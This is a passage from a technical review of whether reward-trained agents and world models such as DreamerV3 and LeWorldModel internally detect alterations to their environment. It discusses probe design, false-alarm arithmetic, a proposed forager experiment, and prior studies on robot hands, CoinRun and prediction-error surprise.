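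Alterations that help the agent are also useful tests. Suppose a probe has learned to separate a slip rate of 0.3 from the normal 0.1, and the researcher then lowers the rate to zero. If the probe tracks an estimate of the slip rate, its output would fall, and it would rank the slip-free runs as more normal than the normal ones, with an AUROC below 0.5. If it tracks a mismatch signal, its output should rise. An ideal observer would need about 29 steps without a slip to reach odds of 20 to 1 that slips had stopped, so the evidence is available to the agent.

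A mismatch signal also has to differ from a response to rare events. Suppose that throughout training, a gust of wind blows the forager one cell sideways about once in 500 steps. A signal that marks improbable events would rise at every gust. Because these gusts are part of the world the forager learned, a mismatch signal should not rise at each one, but it should rise if they start to come every 20 steps.

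Unlucky streaks in the original world need a different standard, because even a perfect detector would respond to them. Ten moves include four or more slips about 1.3% of the time in the original world and 35% of the time in the altered one, so such a streak is evidence of alteration. The detector's signal should fall again as normal moves follow.

### Why most alarms can be false

Probing studies often use equal numbers of normal and altered steps, which hides how a detector would perform when alterations are rare. Suppose 1% of steps are altered, and a detector raises an alarm on 95% of altered steps and 5% of normal ones. Of 10,000 steps, 100 are altered and cause 95 alarms, while the other 9,900 cause 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct.

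The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1% for half of the alarms to be right, and to about 0.1% for 90% to be right. Waiting for two alarms in a row would raise the share of correct alarms from 16% to about 78%, but only if the alteration lasted for both steps and the errors were independent. Errors in an agent state are unlikely to be independent, because whatever caused a false alarm at one step is often still there at the next.

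The same arithmetic applies to an agent that acts on its own signal. A forager that hid near its food at every alarm would be hiding for no reason about five times out of six. Unless hiding lost it little reward or the alterations were very dangerous, it would do better to ignore the signal, even if the signal scored well in a balanced test. So the forager may have such a signal even if it doesn't act on it.

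### A proposed experiment on the forager

These tests can be combined into one experiment. What follows is a proposal for how to run it.

Every forager has the same recurrent network and trains on reward alone. Each episode begins with 50 moves on safe ground. The simulator then carries the forager to the fork with full energy and the lamp off, where it chooses between the short route over three crumbling cells and the long route with its 60% chance of survival. Because this happens in every training episode, being carried to the fork is normal. There are three training conditions:

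- *Fixed world:* the slip rate and the flash rate are always 0.1.
- *Varied world:* each episode draws both rates at random between 0 and 0.5.
- *Troubled world:* in 20% of episodes, one of several things goes wrong, such as extra slips, shifted position readings or food that spoils early. After the fork the forager has to keep feeding itself, and the best response to every trouble is to stay close to known food. The lamp never changes.

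The fixed and varied worlds allow a clean comparison because alterations A and B are both new to foragers from the fixed world and both familiar to foragers from the varied one. Evidence of the two alterations builds up equally fast, but only the slips affect survival.

The researcher trains ten foragers in each condition and keeps a copy of each network from before training. The test then has five steps:

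1. Choose the comparisons and the sizes of the alterations before seeing any probe results, as Mittag and colleagues did for their detectors.
2. Branch each test run at the start of the 50 moves, alter one copy, and replay the same actions in both. Use the same random numbers too, so that every slip in the normal copy also happens in the altered one.
3. Save both agent states at the fork, where the current observation is identical. Train a linear probe on these pairs, and never split a pair between the training and test sets. An ideal observer who knew the two possible rates would name the right world about 97% of the time, which sets the ceiling.
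4. Repeat the probing on the untrained copy of the network and with arbitrary labels.
5. Erase, raise and transplant the decoded signal at the fork, and record the forager's route and how far it later strays from food. Compare this with random edits of the same size and with edits to the lamp signal.

Each trained forager should count as one result, however many runs it contributes. A thousand more runs measure one forager more precisely, but they don't show what another round of training would produce. In one of Allchin's tasks, the success rate of the same edit ranged from 4% to 47% across five trained agents. The probability that all ten foragers in a condition would beat their own untrained copies by luck is 1 in 1,024.

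Replication matters most for the transfer test. In a random network, the directions for slips and for the lamp may be slightly aligned by chance, so a probe trained on slips could score 0.6 on the lamp in one forager and 0.4 in another. Only a consistent result across foragers would suggest a shared signal.

The results should distinguish three possibilities:

| Test | Leftover trace of the inputs | Parameter tracking | Mismatch representation |
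|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for extra slips, compared with the untrained copy | No better | Better | Better |
| The same probe on runs without slips | AUROC below 0.5 | AUROC below 0.5 | AUROC above 0.5 |
| Probe trained on other alterations, tested on the lamp | About 0.5 on average | About 0.5 on average | Above 0.5 |
| Raising the decoded signal | No more effect than a random edit | The forager takes the long route | The forager becomes cautious in the same way as under any alteration |

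The theorems on reward suggest that foragers from the fixed world should show only leftover traces of either rate, since they had no reason to track them. Foragers from the varied world should track the slip rate and show at most leftover traces of the lamp. For the troubled world, the theorems are consistent with either a separate detector for each trouble or one shared signal. A mismatch representation in the fixed-world foragers would be the most surprising result, because their training did not reward one.

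If the foragers from the varied world don't appear to track slips either, their survival at the fork can help explain why. Across the slip rates in their training, a forager that ignores its slips can survive at most 60% of the time, while one that knew the exact rate would survive about 66% of the time. Survival near 60% would suggest that the training algorithm failed to teach the foragers to track slips. The researcher could then check that the same network is able to do so by training it directly to report the slip rate. Survival clearly above 60% would mean that the foragers do use their slips and that the probe missed it.

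## What do agents trained only on reward encode about an altered world?

Researchers have run parts of this experiment on agents that learned from reward, but apparently never all of it. Most of the evidence concerns familiar alterations, and there is much less about novel ones. When the alteration is familiar, the agent's memory often contains information about what changed, especially if the reward depends on it.

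### A robot hand and the size of its cube

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a policy in simulation and then used it to turn a real Rubik's cube with a robot hand. They couldn't make the simulator match reality exactly, so they varied it from episode to episode. By the end of training, the cube's size ranged from 49 to 66 millimetres and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s². The policy wasn't given these values, but it had a recurrent memory in which evidence about them could build up.

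Akkaya and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe to predict from the agent's memory whether a quantity, such as the cube's size or mass, was above or below its average. They tested the probe in simulated worlds with new values of these quantities. The probe did little better than guessing at the first step of an episode. As the robot hand handled the cube, the probe's accuracy rose above 80% for size but was only 50–60% for mass.

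Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the memory holds less information about mass because mass matters less for turning the cube's faces. In support, they found more information about mass in a policy that flips a block by tossing it around. Another possible explanation is that the hand gets little evidence of the cube's mass while gripping it firmly. Training a probe on the full history of observations would help decide between these explanations by showing how much evidence the hand had received.

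A second probe predicted which of eight equal ranges contained the cube's size. Random guessing leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. The probe's uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in the first five seconds and then levelled off near 2 bits, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely size ranges. Akkaya and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the policy stores only what it needs to act optimally, but the plateau is weak evidence for that. They trained the probe only on memories from 4.8 seconds into the episode, so it could miss information that the network later stored in another form. The hand's observations may also contain too little information for a more exact estimate.

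The probe identified cube size more accurately in policies trained on more varied worlds. Across four policies for the block task, in order of increasing variety, its accuracy was 68%, 75%, 79% and 83%. This fits the argument that varied training gives an agent a reason to track what varies. However, the policies with more variety also trained for longer, with training time rising from less than a day to about two weeks across the first three, so variety may not be the only cause.

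Other experiments tested whether the hand uses its memory. In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds. After the 10th and 30th flips, Akkaya and colleagues wiped the memory without changing anything in the world. Flips immediately took longer, then sped up again. The hand therefore relies on something in its memory, but wiping all of it can't show that the hand relies on information about the cube's size in particular.

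In another set of trials, Akkaya and colleagues left the memory alone and redrew all the varied quantities at once. Flips slowed and then recovered as before, but the hand failed more often than it did after a memory wipe. They write that the policy was probably "surprised" by the sudden change and acted in ways that suited the old world. An out-of-date estimate of the cube's size would have the same effect, even if nothing in the network encoded the fact that the world had changed. Selection may also have contributed, because a hand that reaches its tenth flip is more likely than average to be in an easy world, and the redraw replaces that world with an average one.

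For familiar alterations, the altered quantity can be decoded from the hand's memory, and the hand uses the memory as a whole. This is consistent with parameter tracking, but establishing it would require editing the estimate of cube size and checking that the grip changes to match. The probing experiments also lack two of the controls described earlier: an untrained network and a probe that reads only the current observation. The second control matters because, once the fingers are wrapped around the cube, their positions alone might reveal its size.

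### Does training remove what reward doesn't need?

The results for cube mass do not show whether an agent drops information that doesn't affect its reward. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested this more directly by giving agents noisy readings of variables that had no effect on reward.

They trained recurrent networks by Q-learning, which teaches a network to estimate the future reward of each action. Because they had written the environments, they could calculate or approximate the belief state that an ideal reasoner would hold after the same history. At intervals during training, they estimated the mutual information between this belief and the network's hidden state. Each result is an average over four training runs.

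In one task, the agent learns at the start which way a treasure lies, walks down a corridor of length 50, and must then turn toward the treasure. The agent can be in any of 102 states, so a perfect record of its state takes log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The best networks encoded about 6.5 bits, and no network that encoded less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

Only one of those bits gives the treasure's direction. The rest describe the agent's position in the corridor, which determines how soon the reward will come. Later rewards count for less in this task, so a network has to track position to estimate future reward accurately. This agrees with the earlier argument that estimating an action's value can require more information than choosing the best action.

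In a second task, the agent walks on a mountain and observes only a noisy measure of its altitude. The alteration is a familiar one: at the start of each episode, the simulator turns the agent to face north, south, east or west without telling it which, so the same command can move it in different directions in different episodes. Reward rose sharply as the mutual information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. But the mutual information covers position and orientation together, so it doesn't show how well the hidden state encoded orientation, which is the part that corresponds to an altered rule.

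Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, much like the forager's lamp. The agent received a noisy reading of each one at every step. During training, its hidden state gained information about the variables relevant to reward and lost information about the added ones. Both trends continued long after the agent had learned the best policy.

So training seems to remove some irrelevant information even though the reward never penalises the agent for keeping it, possibly because activity caused by irrelevant inputs makes the network's estimates of future reward less accurate. But much of the information remained. With four irrelevant variables in the corridor task, the hidden state still held more information about them than about the corridor, because four random drifts contain much more information than the corridor does. A probe might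 therefore be able to read the lamp's flashes from a well-trained forager, though less accurately than from the same forager early in training.

These variables drifted in the same way throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the hidden state would register a change in how they drift. It also shows only that the information is decodable, not that the agent uses it. A separate neural network estimated the mutual information, and it can find information in forms that the agent doesn't use. Reward and mutual information rose together, but many things improve together during training, and Lambrechts and colleagues did not edit the hidden state to see whether the agent's choices depended on it. They did follow the same networks through training, which provides a comparison that the study of the robot hand lacks.

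They also ran the networks on histories from other policies, including a fully random one. The networks still encoded more information about the belief as training progressed, but they encoded less when the actions were noisier. An alteration would also produce unusual histories, so an agent might get worse at tracking the state of its world just when that world changes.

A brief disturbance may leave no lasting trace in an agent's hidden state, so a later check could miss it. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* studied agents that repeated the same maze or game many times, keeping their memory between attempts. As an agent settled on a route, its hidden state began to follow a repeating loop. When the researchers disturbed either the hidden state or the environment, the hidden state briefly left the loop and then returned to it. In untrained networks,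 small differences between two runs grew. These experiments did not change any rules. A lasting change such as Alteration B would keep disturbing the hidden state and might shift the loop to a new place, where a probe could detect it.

### What else an agent can build from reward

More recent studies have looked for richer information in the memories of agents that face a new environment in every episode. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, describe foraging agents that must eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators to survive on a 96 × 96 grid. Food comes from scattered patches that run out and slowly refill. Each time an agent dies, it starts again in an arena it has never seen.

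The agents began each life by looping out from the starting point and back. Later, they mostly walked directly between patches they had already found. They tended to prefer recently visited patches that had yielded more food. A decoder trained on the hidden state could also predict an agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as a sign of planning, but an agent that walks straight from one patch to another is easy to predict from its position and heading. The decoder was also a recurrent network, so it may have computed part of the answer itself. A second decoder that received only the agent's observations would show how much the hidden state adds. The agents were also trained to report their position relative to the starting point, so reward alone didn't shape everything in their memories.

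In some but not all training runs, the agents preferred patches where their own reports of position were more uncertain. This could mean that the agents act on a signal of their own uncertainty, which would be related to a mismatch signal. However, the finding is only a correlation, and the uncertainty is about the agent's location in a world whose rules have not changed.

Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, studied a wheeled robot over 262 episodes in a real building. The robot's policy learned in simulation, mainly from reward, but also had to report the direction and distance of its goal. A probe could use the policy's hidden state to reconstruct a map of the obstacles around the robot. A linear probe predicted the robot's path over about the next six seconds with an average position error of 0.77 metres.

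The robot's observations already include estimates of its position and velocity, so some of this accuracy could come from the latest observation rather than from memory. Janny and colleagues tested the use of memory separately by resetting it to zero at regular intervals. Success on the real robot fell from 100% to 85% with a reset every 30 seconds, and to 75% with a reset every three seconds. However, the robot succeeded only 40% of the time unless they cleared its memory once near the goal. As with the robot hand, these resets show that the memory as a whole affects behaviour, but not which part of its contents does.

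The clearest evidence that a reward-trained agent uses specific contents of its memory still comes from Sokoban. In the experiment described earlier, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's memory, and its moves changed as intended in about half of cases. But they edited information about which way boxes would move, in a game whose rules never changed.

### When the change is new

Agents sometimes cope with changes they never encountered in training. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the real robot hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. They had not trained the policy for any of this, but it still flipped and turned the cube several times under every condition. They did not count its successes or examine its memory during these trials, so it may have been robust enough to carry on without encoding the change.

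Akkaya and colleagues also disabled a random joint in the middle of a trial in simulation. This counts as a novel alteration only if joints never failed during training. The hand's failure rate jumped and then gradually declined, which they attribute to learning. Part of the decline could instead occur because trials in which the hand fails drop out, so later flips come increasingly from trials where the broken joint matters little. They avoided this problem when measuring flip times by including only trials that reached 50 flips.

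Hands that lost a joint during a trial never performed quite as well as hands that had started without it. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the memory may have "locked in" some information about the intact hand, or that it did not yet contain enough information about the broken one. If the first explanation is right, the hand needed a trigger to discard its old estimates, which a mismatch signal could provide. The memory probes could have helped to decide between these explanations, but they covered only four properties (the cube's size and mass, gravity, and the length of a time step) and used data from ordinary episodes.

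The navigation robot gives a similar result. Its simulator used one fixed model of how the robot moves, so any change to that model was new to the agent. Janny and colleagues changed the simulated robot's response time, damping and top speed. To compare these changes on one scale, they measured the average distance between the original and altered robots over the same five seconds of commands. Success fell as that distance grew, most clearly for changes to response time and damping.

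They then trained a second policy on varied dynamics and gave it a summary of the true settings. This policy regained 1 to 31 percentage points of the lost success rate, depending on the change. Because it was given information about the alteration, as the doctor was in Richens and Everitt's example, its success doesn't show that it could have detected one. It had also trained on more varied worlds than the first policy, which could explain some of the improvement.

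Janny and colleagues think the original agent works somewhat like a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object. The filter predicts where the object will be, compares the prediction with a new measurement, and corrects its estimate by a fraction of the difference. If the agent's network did the same, it would compute a prediction error at every step, even though nobody trained it to output predictions of its next observation. That error would grow when the robot stopped moving as expected, whichever part of its motion had changed, so it would be an obvious place to look for a mismatch signal.

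The evidence that the agent compares predictions with measurements is indirect, however. The agent does worse when researchers corrupt either the robot's dynamics or its measurements of its own movement, as expected if it relies on both. In this study, the researchers probed the agent for future positions and maps, but not for the gap between prediction and measurement.

The real robot's policy had trained with a top speed of 1 metre per second. When Janny and colleagues limited the robot to 0.7 metres per second, its success rate rose from 85% to 100%. Anyone watching for a drop in performance would have missed this change, so the speed limit would be a useful test for a mismatch signal, like lowering the forager's slip rate to zero.

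### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right. When they then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. The agents avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before and sometimes touched the coin by accident.

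Moving the coin is a novel alteration for these agents, since its position never varied during training. The coin's position also matters to their reward, unlike the forager's lamp. But in training, running to the right always earned the same reward as running to the coin, so an agent had no need to look for it. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin randomly in between 2% and 11% of training levels, agents became less likely to run past it. To the extent that these agents went to the coin wherever it was, they must have used its position.

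The original study measured only behaviour, so it could not show whether an agent that ran past the coin had registered it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked inside such an agent. They paired it with an expert that had trained on moved coins, and compared several rules for when the expert should take over. Each rule triggered a request for help when some measurement crossed a threshold, so the agent did not itself choose to ask.

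Under the first rules, the agent requested help when its action probabilities showed no clearly best action. Most of the requests came at the far right wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realises there that the coin is missing. During training, however, the level ended when the agent reached the coin by that wall, so it had no practice at standing there without one. A simpler possibility is that its action probabilities were uncertain merely because training had never shaped them for this situation.

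Another rule for requesting help used an anomaly detector on the agent's latent features, which were the activations in the second-to-last layer of the policy network. The detector learned what these features looked like on normal levels and flagged unusual ones. Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between the detector's response and the appearance of a misplaced coin, though one might expect a correlation if the agent registered the coin as unusual. Over 1,000 test levels, the rule worked about as well as requesting help at random moments.

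To see what a better rule could achieve, they trained two controllers directly on levels with moved coins. Each controller decided at every step whether the agent or the expert should act:

| What the controller received | Help requested when the coin was present | Help requested when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's latent features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

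The first controller shows that the coin was visible in the image, so the agent's observations contained evidence of the alteration. The second mostly called the expert near ledges, whether or not a coin was there, and did well because many coins were on ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. A controller trained to earn reward will rely on ledges if they work well enough, even if it could also have found the coin. The anomaly detector could easily miss a small but consistent trace of the coin among much larger differences in scenery. The second controller made requests about half as often when the coin was present. Its only input was the latent features, so if that difference is more than chance, the features carry at least some information correlated with the coin. That information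 may only be about the agent's surroundings, such as whether there is a ledge nearby.

To test the claim directly, a researcher could train a linear probe to distinguish the agent's activations on pairs of images that differ only in whether there is a coin in the middle of the level, with an untrained network as a control. It would also be worth probing earlier layers, since the network might process the coin there and discard that information before the layer that Trinh and colleagues used. Until someone does this, the moved coin shows that an agent can fail to *use* an alteration that is plainly visible to it, but we don't know whether its internal state carries a trace of the alteration.

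### A probe for approaching failure

A more recent study, *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026), reports a high probe score, but for a different question. It tests OpenVLA, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. OpenVLA learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, so it is not a reward-trained agent. In the study, it attempted five household-style manipulation tasks in simulation, 20 times each. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut its success rate from 57% to 17%.

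A linear probe was trained on the model's activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. In the failed episodes with the black rectangle, it ranked those steps above earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the model's actions varied when the image moved slightly scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

The high AUROC does not show whether the model registered the alteration. Every step in the comparison came from an episode with the rectangle in place, so a probe that detected only the rectangle would have scored about 0.5. The probe separates one part of an altered episode from another. The score might not even reflect failure, because when no specific error occurred, Mahato and Ren took the time limit as the moment of failure. In those episodes, the probe could succeed by recognising how far the episode had progressed.

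Average precision, which measures how many of the highest-scoring steps are close to a failure, was only 0.352. It is much lower than the AUROC because such steps are rare. With a threshold set on normal episodes, the probe raised 3.32 warnings per episode even when the image was unaltered.

The probe also had an advantage because Mahato and Ren trained and tested it on separate runs that started from the same simulator states. When they applied it without retraining to a different alteration, in which the camera image shifted around, its AUROC fell to 0.689 and its average precision to 0.062. Some of what the probe had learned about failures under the first alteration carried over to failures under the second. To show that the agent represents the mismatch itself, a probe would have to transfer between alterations whether or not the agent fails.

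A third alteration, which changed the image's colours, illustrates the difference. It caused no failures in 100 episodes, so Mahato and Ren could not score the failure probe on it. This is strange, since the model failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images. A harmless change like this one would be a good transfer test for detecting alterations, as the lamp is for the forager. Mahato and Ren did not edit the activations, so even the signal of approaching failure reaches only the decodable rung.

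### Has anyone tested the question directly?

A direct test would need an agent trained only on reward, a novel alteration, a probe for that alteration, and edits that show whether the agent uses what the probe finds. None of these studies has all four, and there seems to be no well-established result from a study that does. It is hard to be sure, because a relevant experiment could have been described as work on "distributional shift", "out-of-distribution generalization" or "non-stationarity". Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that work under these names often concerns the same underlying changes.

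Wibowo and colleagues changed different parts of a grid world while agents were learning in it. Their framework scores agents, as is usual in this field, on how far reward falls, how long it takes to recover and how much of it comes back. These scores are useful for comparing training methods, but an agent can recover by trial and error without ever representing that a rule has changed. They leave working out from observed data alone which part of a world has changed to future research.

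The robot hand experiments came closest to a direct test, because Akkaya and colleagues both changed the hand's world during a trial and probed its memory, though not together. They could have run the probe for cube size before and after redrawing the simulator's settings, to see how quickly the estimate moved to its new value and whether failures happened while it was still out of date. To look for a mismatch signal, they could have trained another probe to recognise a broken joint and tested it on a hand in a rubber glove.

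## Does an agent that learns to predict its world notice by itself?

When someone alters the world, the prediction error of an agent's world model should rise, and that rise could be used to detect the change. Researchers who compute this error often see it jump. In the standard designs, though, the policy never receives the error, so a jump doesn't change the agent's behavior.

### How DreamerV3 makes and checks a prediction

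DreamerV3's agent state has two parts, a recurrent memory h and an encoding z of the latest observation. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, give the equations that connect them. At each step, a network first updates the memory from the previous memory, encoding and action:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

From this memory alone, a *dynamics predictor* assigns a probability p(zₜ | hₜ) to each possible encoding. An encoder then combines the memory with the new observation x to produce a second set of probabilities, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), and the agent draws z from these. The gap between the two is the prediction error, which researchers often call surprise:

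surprise = KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) over encodings drawn from q. It is zero when the prediction matches the encoding. If the encoder is certain of an outcome to which the predictor gave a probability of 0.1, the surprise is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

Training adjusts the predictor to reduce surprise on recorded experience. It also adjusts the encoder to make the encodings easier to predict, but gives this goal a tenth of the weight. Because the model must also reconstruct each observation, the encoder can't make its encodings predictable by discarding the observations.

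In a world with fixed rules, surprise falls as the model learns. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) tracked this in the DreamerV2 agent. Early in training, the novelty test flagged every observation. Later, the average surprise settled and then declined steadily.

The policy trains on imagined sequences. Each starts from a recorded observation and runs for 16 steps, with the policy supplying the actions and the dynamics predictor supplying the encodings.

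### Does the error reach the policy?

Researchers can compute surprise at any step, but the trained agent doesn't need it to act. DreamerV3 acts by updating h, encoding the observation and sampling an action from the policy. None of these steps uses the dynamics predictor, so deleting it after training wouldn't change the agent's behavior.

An unexpected observation affects the agent state, because the encoder reads it and the next memory depends on the encoding. The encoder also receives h, which contains everything that went into the prediction, so it has enough information to work out how wrong the prediction was. But training doesn't require it to record this error. When the forager slips, for example, z has to describe where the forager is now, but it need not contain any trace of where the model predicted it would be. Researchers could test for such a trace with a probe on h and z,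 but no one seems to have published a result from one.

Even if the agent state contained a record of surprise, the policy would get almost no training in responding to it. The policy learns from imagined sequences, where each new encoding comes from the predictor itself, so no observation ever contradicts a prediction. The exception is the start of each sequence, which comes from a recorded observation that may have been surprising when it occurred. If a rare gust of wind had always been followed by danger, the policy could learn to be careful after a gust, but that caution might not carry over to other kinds of surprise.

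For an agent to act on its prediction error, the architecture must pass the error to the policy, and the policy must learn to use it in training. A designer could meet both requirements by giving the policy the error as an extra input and training it in worlds where responding to the error earns reward.

### Altering the world of a trained DreamerV3 agent

In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) kept DreamerV3's world model running after training. At each step, the model predicted the next 16 observations. Once those steps had passed, the researchers computed the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual observations.

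In one simulation, a two-legged figure walked normally for 500 steps before gravity increased by 50%. The figure dropped to its knees and kept trying to get up, and the agent's prediction error rose with each fall. In another, a robot arm was holding a ball at a target when its elbow's gear ratio tripled, so that the joint turned further for the same command. The smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0.

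Neither result separates the effect of the changed rules from other causes of prediction error. The walker's error peaked when the walker fell, so the peaks may reflect postures that were rare in training, and a fall under normal gravity might produce the same peaks. The arm's error had reached about 1.5 earlier in the same episode, while the arm was picking up the ball with a working elbow. Any fixed threshold low enough to detect the faulty elbow would also have raised a false alarm then.

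They also flew a real quadcopter around the corners of a square and hit it with a broomstick. The prediction error peaked clearly and then returned to its earlier level. A blow is a brief disturbance that leaves the world's rules unchanged, so this is weak evidence about alterations. But the move from simulation to reality was a lasting alteration. The real quadcopter climbed more slowly than the simulated one, so the predictions of its vertical speed stayed wrong throughout the flight.

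Domberg and Schildbach could detect most of their changes from the overall prediction error, but couldn't distinguish some of them from noise. They present individual examples and give no detection or false-alarm rates. In every test, the researchers saw the error but the policy didn't receive it. They suggest that future work could feed the error back to the agent and train it to respond, but that agent would then have been trained to look for change.

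### When objects teleport

DreamerV3 acts without using its predictions. Other agents use a world model to plan, so a failed prediction might affect their behavior more. One example is LeWorldModel, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained on recorded images and actions without any reward. An encoder turns each image into 192 numbers, and a predictor uses these numbers and an action to predict the numbers for the next image. To reach a goal, the system predicts the results of many action sequences and chooses the one whose predicted end point is closest to the encoding of a goal image.

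The planner compares its predictions with the goal but never with what happened after its last action. If something goes wrong, it makes a new plan from the latest image. The new plan can correct the agent's course without the planner recording that a prediction failed.

To test whether the model detects impossible events, Maes and colleagues borrowed a method from developmental psychology, in which researchers check whether infants look longer at events that violate their expectations. In three simulated environments, they compared normal runs with runs in which an object suddenly changed colour or teleported to a random place. They measured surprise as the difference between the predicted and actual encodings. Surprise rose sharply after teleportation, and the increase was statistically significant in all three environments. Colour changes caused a smaller increase that was not significant.

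Two other world models gave different results. In two of the environments, surprise rose for both colour changes and teleportation in both models. In the third, where a robot arm moves a cube, one model gave a weaker and inconsistent response, and the other gave no significant response to either colour changes or teleportation. Surprise therefore depends on what a model's encoder picks up and how well its predictor works.

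The actions in these tests came from an expert policy in two environments and a partly random policy in the third, not from LeWorldModel. The results show that researchers can measure an error when an object teleports, but not whether an agent would respond to it.

### Alterations that stay predictable

Teleportation happens once, whereas an alteration may last for the rest of the agent's life. Suppose the forager's position readings shift by one cell at step 100 and stay shifted. The first shifted reading looks like a jump, but after that each move changes the reading by one cell as usual, so the world model predicts well again. The next large error might not come until the forager reaches the place where the food seems to be and can't eat it.

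A short memory makes the initial error fade faster. LeWorldModel's predictor receives at most the last three images, so its input soon contains nothing from before the change.

*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared isolated and consistent errors in a task where LeWorldModel pushes a block. False images misled the model about the block's position by about 17 pixels. A single false image in an otherwise normal clip raised surprise to 23–132 times its usual level, and a detector flagged every such clip. When all the images were false in a consistent way, surprise was only 2.8–5.6 times its usual level, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flagged 42–59% of the clips.

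The consistent false images still reduced the planner's success rate from about 87% to 35% and 25% at the two strongest settings. Surprise was several times higher than normal, but the planner had no way to respond to it. Bhosikar and colleagues designed these images to mislead the encoder, so the detection rates may not apply to ordinary sensor faults.

### Why randomness can hide a change or look like one

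Surprise also depends on how random the world is. Suppose the forager's world model has learned that slips occur with probability 0.1. A slip then causes 2.303 nats of surprise, and a successful move causes 0.105. The table shows the average surprise per move at different slip rates, for this model and for one that has learned the new rate from recent moves.

| Actual slip rate | Model still predicts 0.1 | Model predicts the actual rate |
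|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.3 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| 0.5 | 1.204 | 0.693 |

Alteration B raises the slip rate to 0.3, which more than doubles the first model's surprise. But if slips stop altogether, the model's surprise falls to a third of the normal level, so an alarm for high surprise would give that altered world a more normal score than the original.

The second model could belong to a forager that trained on many slip rates. A rate of 0.3 is then familiar, and the model predicts slips as well as possible. Its surprise is still almost twice as high as at 0.1, because slips are harder to predict when they are neither rare nor certain. Surprise can therefore rise in a world the agent already knows, and it falls when slips unexpectedly stop, so it fails both of the tests that separate a mismatch signal from a slip estimate.

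The gap between the two columns measures how wrong the first model is, and the rest of the surprise is ordinary randomness. At a rate of 0.3, the gap is 0.154 nats per move, which is exactly how fast an outside observer who knows both rates gathers evidence of the change. Separating the model's error from the randomness requires an estimate of the new rate as well as the old prediction.

Randomness can also prevent a change from affecting surprise. If the lamp flashed on half of all steps during training, a good model would give flashes and dark steps a probability of 0.5 each, so each would cause ln 2 (about 0.693) nats of surprise. If the lamp then started flashing on every step, surprise would stay the same, although an observer who counted flashes would notice the change almost immediately.

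To keep DreamerV3 focused on reconstructing observations, Hafner and colleagues stop penalising surprise once it falls below 1 nat, which adds to the problem. If slips were the only uncertain thing in the forager's world, the predictor could give them any probability between about 0.37 and 0.63 and still reach the lowest possible loss, although the true rate is 0.1. If the predicted probability were 0.5, Alteration B would not affect surprise. The effect should be weaker in richer worlds, where other uncertain events at the same step can push surprise above the limit. Still, low training loss doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of small risks.

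### Adding a detector or a response

Several research groups have built systems that add the missing connection between prediction error and a decision. These systems show what prediction error can be used for, but they help answer whether an agent notices *by itself* only to the extent that nobody designed the relevant part to look for change.

Zollicoffer and colleagues built a detector that needs almost no design choices. It has no threshold to tune because it compares prediction errors within DreamerV2's world model. The model predicts the current encoding once with its memory but no image, and once with the image but an empty memory. If the sum of these two errors exceeds the error from having neither, the detector flags the observation as novel. They tested it on changes such as new lava in a grid world and invisible cars in an Atari game. The world model's training supplied every quantity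 in the comparison, but the researchers chose the comparison, and the result did not affect the policy. In their view, a system has to detect a change before it can halt the agent or let it adapt its policy.

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues used surprise to control what the policy receives. They found that DreamerV3's surprise grew as they added noise to its sensors. Their system chooses the combination of sensors that gives the lowest surprise, and the policy acts on an encoding of those sensors alone. To prepare the agent for missing inputs, they hid random sensors during training. For agents with a single sensor, the system rejects images whose reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations from the normal average, and the agent relies on its own predictions until an acceptable image arrives.

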